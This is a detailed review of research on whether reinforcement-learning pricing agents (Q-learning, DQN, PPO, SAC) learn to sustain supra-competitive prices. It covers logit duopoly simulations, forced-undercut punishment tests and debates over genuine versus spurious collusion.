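Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 per unit to supply, and customers can buy either product or neither. A seller that charges pᵢ while its rival charges pⱼ sells

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) + exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

units and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. Economists call this logit demand and often fit it to real industries. The parameter a = 2 is the quality of each product, and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The third parameter, μ = 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers. The smaller it is, the more sales a price cut takes from the rival.

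A seller can't gain by changing its own price while the other's stays fixed when its margin, pᵢ − 1, equals μ/(1 − qᵢ). If both sellers charge the same price, this condition holds at 1.473, the Nash price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925, the monopoly price.

| | Price | Units each seller sells | Profit of each seller per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
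| Profit gain of 85 per cent | about 1.77 | 0.418 | 0.320 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |

The sellers face the same temptation as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If one charges the monopoly price, the other maximizes its profit for that period by charging about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 instead of 0.337. Under grim trigger, the sellers could in theory sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is above (T − R)/(T − P) = (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4.

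### The sellers

Both sellers set their prices at the same time and use the Q-learning rule given earlier. Calvano and colleagues study one combination of settings in most detail:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Available prices | 15, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97 |
| State | Both prices in the previous period, so 15 × 15 = 225 states |
| Q-table | 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries for each seller |
| Learning rate α | 0.15 |
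| Discount factor γ | 0.95 |
| Exploration rate after t periods | exp(−0.000004t) |
| Initial estimates | Average profit against a rival that prices at random, divided by 1 − γ |
| Initial state | Random |
| Stopping rule | Neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, or one billion periods have passed |
| Repetitions | 1,000 sessions |

The sellers start by pricing entirely at random. The exploration rate is still 14 per cent after 500,000 periods and falls to 2 per cent after a million. Random choices alone update each entry in each seller's Q-table about 20 times.

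The 15 prices include neither the Nash price nor the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the lowest available price above the Nash price, their profit gain would be about 12 per cent, so a gain of that size is not evidence of collusion.

### What the sellers learned

The average profit gain was 85 per cent. Each seller therefore earned on average about 0.320 per period (0.223 + 0.85 × (0.337 − 0.223)), which is 44 per cent more than at the Nash price and 5 per cent less than at the monopoly price.

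Prices were further from the monopoly level than profits were, because profit changes little near its maximum. If both sellers charge the same price, they need to charge only about 1.77 to earn 0.320, which gives a price-based collusion index of about 0.65. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found nearly the same outcome, with an average index of 0.668.

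The two sellers settled on the same price in 28 per cent of sessions, and in another 37 per cent each held a constant price that differed from the other's. Prices alternated in a two-period cycle in 24 per cent of sessions and followed longer cycles in the rest.

Calvano and colleagues computed the best reply to each seller's final policy to check whether the sellers were missing a profitable move. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply in the states they actually reached. The average profit gain in those sessions was also 85 per cent, so missed profitable moves do not seem to explain the high prices. The researchers attribute the prices to a learned reward-punishment scheme, because a seller that they forced to undercut usually earned less as a result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this explanation, based on their own best-reply calculations.

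High prices depended on patience and memory. The profit gain fell steadily as the discount factor fell, reaching 16 per cent at γ = 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold. The gain rose slightly at still lower values, perhaps because a lower γ also gives new profits more weight in each update, which can disrupt learning while the rival explores. Calvano and colleagues report in their appendix that sellers with no memory had a gain of 18.5 per cent. Since the choice of available prices can account for up to 12 percentage points of these gains, spontaneous coupling seems to have added little. But the memoryless sellers also had a higher learning rate and stopped exploring much sooner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

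### More sellers, unequal costs and changing demand

| Change to the market | Profit gain, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Three sellers | 64 |
| Three sellers, with more exploration and a lower learning rate | 75 |
| Four sellers | 56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71 |
| Random demand, a₀ = −0.15, 0 or 0.15 | 80 |
| Random demand, a₀ = −0.25, 0 or 0.25 | 70 |
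| A third seller enters and leaves at random | 57–58 |

Part of the drop with more sellers comes from poorer learning. A third seller increases each Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and a fourth increases it to more than 750,000. If the exploration schedule stays the same, the sellers try each entry far less often. With three sellers, reducing exploration more slowly and using a lower learning rate recovered about half of the drop.

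Unequal sellers have to divide the gain as well as raise prices. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes this as solving a coordination problem and a bargaining problem at once. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the less efficient seller benefited more from the high prices. When its rival's cost was 0.25, its profit rose 44 per cent more, relative to the Nash level, than its rival's did. Maximising joint profit would have required the less efficient seller to give up sales to its rival, with no way to be paid for them. The lower profit gain therefore partly reflects how the sellers divided the market, and does not necessarily mean that they found it harder to coordinate.

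In the runs with random demand, the appeal of buying nothing changed independently every period, and the sellers set their prices before seeing it. They still kept most of their gain. Entry and exit by a third seller, which had a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance of entering or leaving in each period, reduced the gain more. The sellers then reached an equilibrium in fewer than one session in ten. A forced undercut was profitable more than half the time, so high prices in this version are weak evidence that the sellers punish undercutting effectively.

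In another variation, the researchers set all initial estimates to the same high value and switched off random exploration, and the sellers colluded almost perfectly. The optimistic estimates still made them try new prices, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that Calvano's group later classed the resulting high prices as spurious.

### How long learning takes

Sellers took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle, depending on the exploration schedule. With a learning rate of 0.125 and exploration that faded two and a half times as fast as in the main experiment, the average was 850,000 periods, which would take eight years if a seller changed its price every five minutes.

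Profits rose above the competitive level well before learning ended, even after accounting for the profit that random prices earn on this grid. A firm could also train its program in a simulator, where a session takes seconds. But it would need a good model of its market and of its rivals' programs, and what a seller learned with one partner mostly did not carry over to another.

### Sellers that take turns

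Real pricing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore simulated Q-learners that take turns. Each price lasts two periods, so a seller setting a new price can already observe its rival's price for the current period. The seller's state consists only of that price, which lets it respond to its rival without a record of earlier rounds.

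The products are identical and cost nothing to supply. The cheaper seller serves the whole market and sells 1 − p units at price p, while sellers that charge the same price split the sales. In the main experiment they choose among seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. The learning rule takes account of the fact that a seller can't change its price in the next period:

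new estimate = profit now + γ × profit next period + γ² × value of the best price after that.

Klein uses a price cycle, rather than a constant Nash price, as the competitive benchmark. The sellers undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches 0, and then one of them raises its price to 4/6. Over the five moves of the cycle, customers pay 0, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Joint profits for those moves are 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, an average of 0.122 per period, or 0.061 for each seller.

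With a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor γ of 0.95 and 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above this benchmark. In 241 of those, the sellers charged the monopoly price. Most of the other runs ended in price cycles. A low discount factor consistently led to competitive outcomes, roughly as in the simultaneous market, but learning broke down when γ was very close to 1.

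When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, the sellers hardly ever reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the same seller always made the costly price increase while its rival waited to undercut it. The rival was playing a best reply and earned roughly the monopoly profit or more. The seller that raised its price earned less and could have done better with another policy, so these cycles depend on its mistake.

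Klein also compares his results with a laboratory experiment in which people played a similar turn-taking game. The Q-learners did no better than the human subjects.

### When each firm chooses its own settings

A researcher who sets up both sellers may give them a combination of settings that competing firms would never choose. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, giving both sellers the same settings each time, and the profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent. Klein reports similar results when only one seller's learning rate varied. Neither test shows whether a firm would earn more by switching to quite different settings.

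In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of settings as a game between two firms. Each firm picks a learning rate, a discount factor and a fixed exploration rate for its Q-learner, with ten possible values for each. The learners then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each firm's payoff is its average profit across all rounds. The researchers simulated all one million pairs of settings 40 times each and looked for pairs in which neither firm could gain by changing its own settings.

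In one such equilibrium, both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices keep fluctuating, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

The equilibrium settings make steady collusion very difficult. Prices run from 0 to 6, the cheaper seller takes all the customers, and demand is 6 minus its price. At the monopoly price of 3 each seller earns 4.5, and undercutting to 2 earns 8 once. Even if the rival then charged 0 forever, that would deter only a learner with a discount factor of at least (8 − 4.5)/8, or about 0.44. The exploration rate also makes at least one seller depart from its preferred price in about 42 per cent of rounds. The firms count every round equally, and they choose an impatient learner because it earns more over the 40,000 rounds.

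Players in Conjeaud's game also chose settings that weakened cooperation. Carissimo and colleagues go further, arguing that highly collusive prices require the designers to coordinate their settings. They call this coordination "algorithm orchestration" and argue that regulators should treat it as explicit collusion.

Their simulations don't fully support that. They claim that letting exploration fade is never in a firm's interest, but the firms in their game could choose only fixed exploration rates. A firm that could explore at first and stop later might do better than any they simulated. Unlike Calvano and colleagues' market, theirs has seven prices, identical products and sellers that remember only the rival's last price. Even if a pair of settings is not an equilibrium, the firms may not have agreed on it, since both could have left the same software on its default settings.

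The result also depends heavily on which profits count. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues judge each learner by the profits its frozen policy earns after training instead of by its profits while learning. The equilibrium discount factor then rises from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate from 0.278 to 0.44. When profits lost to exploration during training are ignored, firms choose patient learners that explore a great deal, which is much closer to what Calvano and colleagues assumed.

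The original finding still shows that two patient Q-learners can reach high prices without instructions to collude, over a wide range of shared settings. It gives much less reason to expect this from firms whose programs learn while selling to real customers, because those firms pay for every experiment and may prefer faster, less patient learners. Training in a simulator would remove most of that cost, but Carissimo and colleagues reply that rivals' programs would then have to train together, which they regard as itself a form of coordination.

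## Whether punishment holds the high prices up

In the strict sense, sellers are tacitly colluding only if each keeps its price high because undercutting would cost it more later than it gains now. Calvano and colleagues believe their Q-learning sellers had learned this, and their main evidence comes from making one seller undercut the other.

### The forced-undercut test

The researchers let two sellers' policies settle and then froze them. For one period, they made one seller charge the price that would earn it the most in that period, after which both sellers followed their learned policies again. The rival then cut its price, and the seller that had undercut it kept its own price low too. Both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods.

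If both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The forced cut lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme, with a short price war followed by a return to cooperation. They never saw permanent punishment, known as grim trigger, which would have trapped sellers that were still exploring.

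They also give two reasons to think the low prices are a punishment and not just a mechanical return to a resting point. After a small forced cut, both sellers' prices fell even lower before they recovered. And across learning settings, the size of the rival's price cut correlated strongly (0.76) with the profit gain.

Neither reason is conclusive. In their figures, the rival nearly always replies with a price between 1.5 and 1.6, whatever price the pair had settled on and however deep the forced cut. Dropping to that range is a larger percentage cut when the starting price is higher, which would produce some correlation by itself. Under the demand formula given earlier, 1.58 is also the most profitable of the 15 prices against a rival that prices at random. Rivals did price almost at random early in training, when sellers saw most of the unusual price pairs, so the low price after a disturbance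 may be partly left over from that period.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spurious collusion if the sellers are only missing a chance to earn more. To tell the two apart, they compared random exploration with optimistic initial estimates. The products were identical, cost 1 per unit to produce, and had a monopoly price of 2.

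Under random exploration, sellers without memory nearly always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers with one-period memory also priced competitively when their discount factor was low, but earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when it was high. With optimistic estimates, prices were high even when the sellers had no memory or hardly valued future profits, so punishment could not have been the reason. Sellers punished forced price cuts in the high-price markets that arose under random exploration, but not in those that arose with optimistic estimates.

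This is good evidence that memory and patience matter under random exploration, as they should if punishment sustains the prices. It is weaker evidence that undercutting is unprofitable, because the test does not cover every way a seller could undercut.

### What the price pattern leaves open

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. If these price wars are punishments, this is odd, because a seller that raises its price alone already loses customers and needs no further deterrent. Some sellers settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them.

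Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing price rises can be part of an equilibrium. In reply to an earlier version of their paper, Calvano and colleagues point out that grim trigger also punishes price rises, so they still class the collusion as genuine. But they find it puzzling that sellers would learn to do this by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated both tests on their 1,024 trained pairs. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Prices then recovered in much the same way as after a cut.

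They attribute the recovery to how frozen policies work. The last two prices determine the next two, so a pair follows a fixed route through the 225 possible states until it repeats. For 914 pairs (89 per cent), every starting state led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so those pairs would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. Trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials, taking 5 periods on average. Pairs with random Q-tables also returned in 70 per cent of trials, taking 14 periods on average.

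The recovery is therefore weak evidence of a reward-punishment scheme, but it isn't evidence against one. Two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from all four of their states, and their punishment can make defection unprofitable.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. For a simple illustration, suppose that seller B plays Pavlov with a high and a low price, and that seller A does the same except that it ignores B's cuts. If a researcher forces A to cut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The test looks like a success, yet B could undercut A in every period without any response.

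Den Boer and colleagues ran their own simulations with two prices and found that a substantial share of the high final prices did not come from collusive equilibria. Changing the learning settings did not fix this. A full test has to check every way either seller could deviate. They could do this for two prices, but with 15 there are too many possibilities to enumerate.

### Sellers paired with strangers

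A seller that has learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners and let them keep learning without random exploration. The average profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched off learning and paired trained sellers with rivals they had not trained with. Collusion disappeared and did not come back, and sellers trained with nearly identical settings played close to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each policy suited only the rival it had trained with.

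Collusion did survive the swap when each seller could remember only its own last price. Such a seller cannot see a rival's price cut and so cannot punish it, which means something other than punishment must have kept those prices high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched frozen sellers from different runs 2,000 times. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7 per cent of the matches. Even when the matched sellers had previously settled on the same price, the index was only 0.138.

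These results show that coordination depends on the particular pair of sellers rather than on either seller alone, but they don't rule out punishment within the pair. Two sellers with grim trigger rules based on different prices would punish each other from the start, even though each rule might work well with its original partner.

In a further test, the researchers paired each seller with a program that played grim trigger, and started play at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut the program and set off permanent punishment. They clearly hadn't learned to recognise a punishing rival in general. But the same caution applies here, because the starting price may have been unfamiliar to many of them, so the test is weaker evidence of how they treated their own partners.

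### How a one-period cut can lose and a planned deviation win

The most direct test is whether a seller could earn more against the partner it trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with Calvano and colleagues that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost a discounted 0.208 afterwards.

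They then calculated the best possible reply to each partner's frozen policy, allowing the seller to change its price in every later period. Switching to this reply raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. These pairs had trained for a fixed two million periods. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent.

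The two results are compatible because a seller in the forced-undercut test returns to its old policy after one period, and under that policy it joins the price war. A seller that plans its deviation doesn't have to return to that policy. In the following hypothetical example, which uses the duopoly's demand formula, both sellers normally charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each.

| Period | One-period cut: seller's price, rival's price | Seller's profit | Lasting cut: seller's price, rival's price | Seller's profit |
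|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.250 | 1.62, 1.54 | 0.239 |
| 3 | 1.62, 1.62 | 0.279 | 1.62, 1.82 | 0.372 |
| 4 | 1.70, 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.62, 1.82 | 0.372 |
| 5 and later | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.62, 1.82 | 0.372 |

With γ = 0.95, the one-period cut lowers the seller's discounted profit by about 0.09. The lasting cut raises it by about 0.83, or 13 per cent. The rival punishes the initial cut the same way in both cases. But when the seller stays at 1.62, the pair reaches prices that the rival hardly ever saw in training, and the rival's table happens to give 1.82 as the reply. The rival would earn more by charging less, but it has never learned this.

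If the rival kept its price at 1.78 forever, undercutting it would add at most about 10 per cent to the seller's profit. The average gain is 17.5 per cent, so many of the best plans probably also lead the rival to raise its price, as in the example. Other plans may mainly help sellers that had settled on unequal prices that were unfavourable to them.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues' finding that both sellers were playing best replies in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation changed only one price at a time and then returned the seller to its learned policy, and they note that it covered only the states the sellers reached. Checking single departures is enough if the check covers every state, as it did for Pavlov. In the example above, a check at the usual prices would miss the profitable plan, because the plan depends on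 what the seller does after the rival responds.

A learning program can find such plans without an exact calculation. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes an experiment in which one pricing program kept learning while its rival's strategy stayed fixed. The first program learned to exploit the rival's collusive strategy with a deviation more complex than a single undercut.

The calculated gains assume that the rival has stopped learning. A rival still updating its table would lose money at 1.82 and might soon lower its price, so the seller's actual gain could be smaller and shorter-lived.

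### High prices that no seller tests

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that their pairs had reached a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about what actually happens, but they can be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires that neither player could gain by deviating, given the other's actual strategy.

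Fading exploration could produce this outcome. As sellers explore less, they keep to a small set of prices and stop correcting their estimates for the rest. A seller that underestimates what a planned deviation would earn has no reason to try it, so its estimate stays too low.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that sellers can get locked into high prices in this way. Their sellers remember the previous period's prices. They explore until a deadline, choosing prices at random but favouring those with higher estimates, and afterwards always charge the price with the highest estimate. All of them will charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold for each seller at the deadline:

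- The high price has the highest estimate, both after the most recent prices and after a period in which everyone charged the high price.
- After such a period, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever.

Neither condition requires undercutting to be unprofitable. Suppose an agent plays the standard prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 against a partner that always cooperates. Cooperating forever earns 3 per round, a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting forever earns 4 per round, a total of 40. If the agent has never defected and its estimate for defecting is still 0, it keeps cooperating and never corrects that estimate.

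A second theorem shows that sellers can reach this point even if all their estimates start at zero. If every seller happens to charge the high price in every period before the deadline, the estimate for that price rises while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero. The probability of this is above zero but can be tiny. With two sellers and 15 prices, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most 1 in 50,625. The true probability may be much higher, because other price sequences can also lead to lock-in.

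The same argument applies to any price that earns a profit, including the competitive one. The theorem therefore explains why high prices can last, but not why sellers would reach them more often than low ones. Chica and colleagues classify this kind of lock-in as spurious. It is permanent, unlike spontaneous coupling, in which agents keep switching between high and low prices.

The sellers in the main duopoly experiment explored for much longer, so Chica and colleagues say the second condition may hold there because sellers have learned that a price cut brings punishment. They also describe estimates that would produce grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. But the sellers would never carry out the punishment once prices had locked in, so an observer who saw only the prices couldn't tell the two cases apart.

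### Evidence that some sellers do punish

In simpler markets, researchers have been able to read some learned strategies directly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that its most successful Q-learners played Pavlov. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learner trained against itself settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for one period, which made collusion worthwhile for both sides. A seller with few prices can try every deviation many times, so its rival's policy may contain fewer untested responses. Den Boer and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always happen, even with two prices.

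Sellers trained with deep learning may also respond differently to price cuts and price rises. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks in a market with the same demand. Each seller observed both current price levels, the direction of its rival's recent price changes and how long they had lasted. It then chose from six moves relative to the rival's price, ranging from a large cut to a rise of three grid steps. The average price was 1.646, which gives a collusion index of 0.38.

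Banerjee then moved one seller's price by two or three grid steps of about 0.079 and held it there for five periods.

| Change in the rival's price | Other seller's response |
|---|---|
| Up two steps | +0.099 |
| Up three steps | +0.066 |
| Down two steps | −0.057 |
| Down three steps | −0.074 |

These sellers followed price rises instead of punishing them, unlike the Q-learners that Epivent and Lambin studied. A seller can follow its rival's price both up and down without a punishment strategy. Under the demand formula, a seller maximizing only its current profit would also lower its price, by about 0.07 after the two-step cut and 0.10 after the three-step cut. The observed cuts were no larger.

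Banerjee's test of an intervention is better evidence. An operator collected commitments from buyers and assigned those buyers to a seller that undercut its rival by enough, so the seller kept some customers even if the rival retaliated. With this protection, a forced price cut that had been unprofitable became profitable, partly because the seller lost less in later periods. Sellers trained under the new rules charged 6.2 per cent above the Nash price, compared with 11.8 per cent under the old rules. This suggests that retaliation had helped keep prices high, although the guaranteed customers also gave sellers a new reason to undercut. Like the original test, the forced-cut comparison leaves out longer planned deviations.

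Punishment and high prices can also occur together without one fully explaining the other. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four electricity generators that learned how much to bid. During training, the networks that estimated future profits could use information about the whole market, so these were not fully independent learners. From 18 versions of the market, the researchers selected three that looked most suitable for testing collusion, and applied three tests to each:

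- They made one generator bid for immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their bids and later returned to their old ones.
- They retrained the generators with very little memory and a very low discount factor.
- They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable immediate bid, to find out whether profits rose at first and then fell below their original level.

In the two low-demand markets, the other generators punished the deviation and then forgave it, and taking turns eventually left generators generally worse off. In the medium-demand market, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found neither pattern. They attribute its high prices to limited transmission capacity, which restricts competition because buyers in some places depend on particular generators.

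Retraining the agents with little memory or patience removed the punishment in both low-demand markets but did not consistently lower the bids. Even in those markets, the high prices seem to have been largely due to limited transmission capacity rather than punishment.

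## Deep reinforcement learning sellers and pricing software in use

Most of the evidence on high prices so far comes from tabular Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. It therefore matters whether other algorithms reach high prices in the same markets. Studies that compare them disagree, partly because they use different measures and tune the algorithms differently.

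### Five algorithms in three markets

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) trained pairs of identical sellers that remembered both prices from the previous period. They ran each combination of algorithm and market 50 times. Tabular Q-learning and deep Q-networks (DQN) chose among 15 prices. PPO, the clipped method from the team games, had two versions, one that chose among 15 prices and one that could choose any price in the range. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for keeping its choices random, could also choose any price.

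In the first market, the sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller serves all customers. The second market is the same except that each seller can supply at most 0.6 units, so some customers may be left for the more expensive seller. The third uses the logit demand from Calvano and colleagues' duopoly.

The researchers classified each run by its last 10,000 periods. They called a run dispersed if the sellers' prices differed on average by more than 20 per cent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. They called any other run competitive if its collusion index was below 0.05 and collusive if it was above. The table gives the percentage of runs in each class.

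| Market | Class | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO, any price | PPO, 15 prices | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products | Competitive | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical products | Collusive | 68 | 36 | 54 | 100 | 84 |
| Identical products | Dispersed | 32 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Capacity limits | Competitive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity limits | Collusive | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
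| Capacity limits | Dispersed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logit demand | Competitive | 0 | 38 | 76 | 40 | 12 |
| Logit demand | Collusive | 52 | 62 | 24 | 60 | 80 |
| Logit demand | Dispersed | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The paper's results show no competitive outcomes in the market with capacity limits, although one sentence in the paper reports them there for all the deep learning algorithms. Except for PPO with identical products, every competitive run used logit demand.

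"Collusive" here means only that prices were above the threshold, which is very low. Under logit demand, a price just 0.023 above the Nash price of 1.473 is enough. Deng and colleagues did not test whether either seller would punish a price cut. The average collusion index, which includes all 50 runs, shows how far prices actually were above the Nash price.

| Algorithm | Identical products | Capacity limits | Logit demand |
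|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| DQN | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| PPO, any price | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| PPO, 15 prices | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| SAC | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

For the algorithms with 15 prices, the collusion threshold is smaller than the gap between adjacent prices. With identical products, the lowest price above cost has an index of 0.14, so a run counts as collusive even if both sellers charge that price, which is an equilibrium of the one-round game. PPO with 15 prices averaged an index of 0.15 and a collusion rate of 100 per cent, so most of its runs were probably of this kind.

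The label is most misleading in the market with capacity limits. Deng and colleagues take the Nash price to be 0 there, as in the market without limits. But under their demand formula, a seller that charges 0.2 against a rival charging 0 still sells 0.2 units to customers the rival can't supply. It earns 0.04, whereas it would earn nothing by also charging 0, so 0 is not a Nash price.

On the grid of 15 prices, a one-round equilibrium does exist in which both sellers charge 2/14, or about 0.143, and each earns 0.061. A seller that undercuts by one step earns only 0.043, because it can't supply more than 0.6 units, and one that raises its price by one step earns 0.040. The collusion index at this equilibrium is 0.29. DQN and PPO with 15 prices ended up at 0.30 and 0.28, and their profits also match the equilibrium. The apparent collusion in every run is therefore probably ordinary competition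 compared with the wrong benchmark.

If sellers in this market can choose any price, there is no equilibrium in which they keep their prices fixed. In equilibrium they would vary their prices at random between about 0.07 and 0.2, for an average index of 0.19. PPO's index was slightly higher, at 0.24. SAC (0.47) and tabular Q-learning (0.82) were well above any competitive benchmark.

The difference between tabular Q-learning and PPO appears in all three markets and is too large for the grid to explain, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that capacity limits make almost every algorithm collude.

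### A second comparison, and sellers with different algorithms

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025), by the same group, repeats the comparison with smaller networks, 20 runs per setting and 15 prices for every algorithm. Under logit demand, the profit gain was about 0.6 for tabular Q-learning, about 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO. In the other two markets, it was about 0.5 for tabular Q-learning and about 0.3 for DQN. PPO's gain was near 0 with identical products and 0.34 with capacity limits.

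In one experiment, a tabular Q-learner trained against another tabular Q-learner, then kept its policy frozen while a new seller using either DQN or PPO learned to compete with it. Under logit demand, the frozen seller kept charging about 1.8 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while both DQN and PPO settled at about 1.6. The new sellers mostly earned more than they would have in a perfect cartel, and the frozen seller earned roughly the Nash profit.

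This supports Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that a seller can exploit a frozen Q-learning policy, and shows that ordinary learning algorithms can find a way to do so. However, the Q-learner had not trained with this rival and couldn't learn in response. Both sellers' prices also stayed well above the competitive level of 1.473.

In another experiment, DQN and PPO competed in two parallel copies of the market. Each copy trained one of the algorithms, and the researchers swapped the updated policies between copies every 1,000 periods. In the copy that trained PPO under logit demand, PPO settled near the Nash price while DQN drifted towards the monopoly price. In the copy that trained DQN, the two had similar average prices. Deng and colleagues conclude that a mixture of algorithms makes high prices less likely. This conclusion is weakly supported, because DQN drifted towards the monopoly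 price in one copy and because swapping policies at intervals is quite different from learning side by side.

The evidence that mixing algorithms lowers prices is stronger for bandit algorithms. Bichler and colleagues tested several in markets with three kinds of demand, and most converged to prices at or near the Nash price. But when every seller used the same version of UCB, prices stayed above the Nash level, as in the experiments on identical bandits described earlier. This effect was much weaker with more than three UCB sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, even if one of them was UCB, prices quickly fell to the Nash level.

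### Studies in which PPO charges more

PPO does not set low prices in every market. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) simulates two airlines that each have a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. Each episode lasts 20 periods, and demand follows the same logit formula. The limited stock raises the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.69, because a seller with few seats gains less from undercutting. After training, PPO had a profit-based collusion index of 0.43 and DQN had 0.23, the reverse of the order that Deng and colleagues found.

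These high prices cannot be an equilibrium. Each seller should undercut in the last period before departure, because no punishment can follow. The threat to punish undercutting in the second-to-last period is therefore empty, and the same reasoning extends back to the first period. But DQN sellers learned to undercut each other only near the end of the episode, after raising their prices together early on.

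Friedrich and colleagues attribute the high prices to rewards and punishments, because each seller lowered its own price when its rival was forced to cut. But the punishment was so mild that it would hardly deter a seller from cutting its price. The seller that made the cut broke even, and its rival lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied SAC in the original logit duopoly. The version it used maximises average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 per cent, close to the 29 per cent that SAC reached in the 2024 comparison. But sellers choosing prices at random over the same range would have had a profit gain of about 40 per cent, so the profits alone are not evidence of collusion.

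Frick forced one seller to undercut the other for one period. This was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests, and in those cases the other seller cut its price for one period, then gradually raised it back. When the forced price cut was repeated for five periods, it remained unprofitable in 83 per cent of those cases. The five-period test is stricter than most, though Frick did not search for the best plan against the rival.

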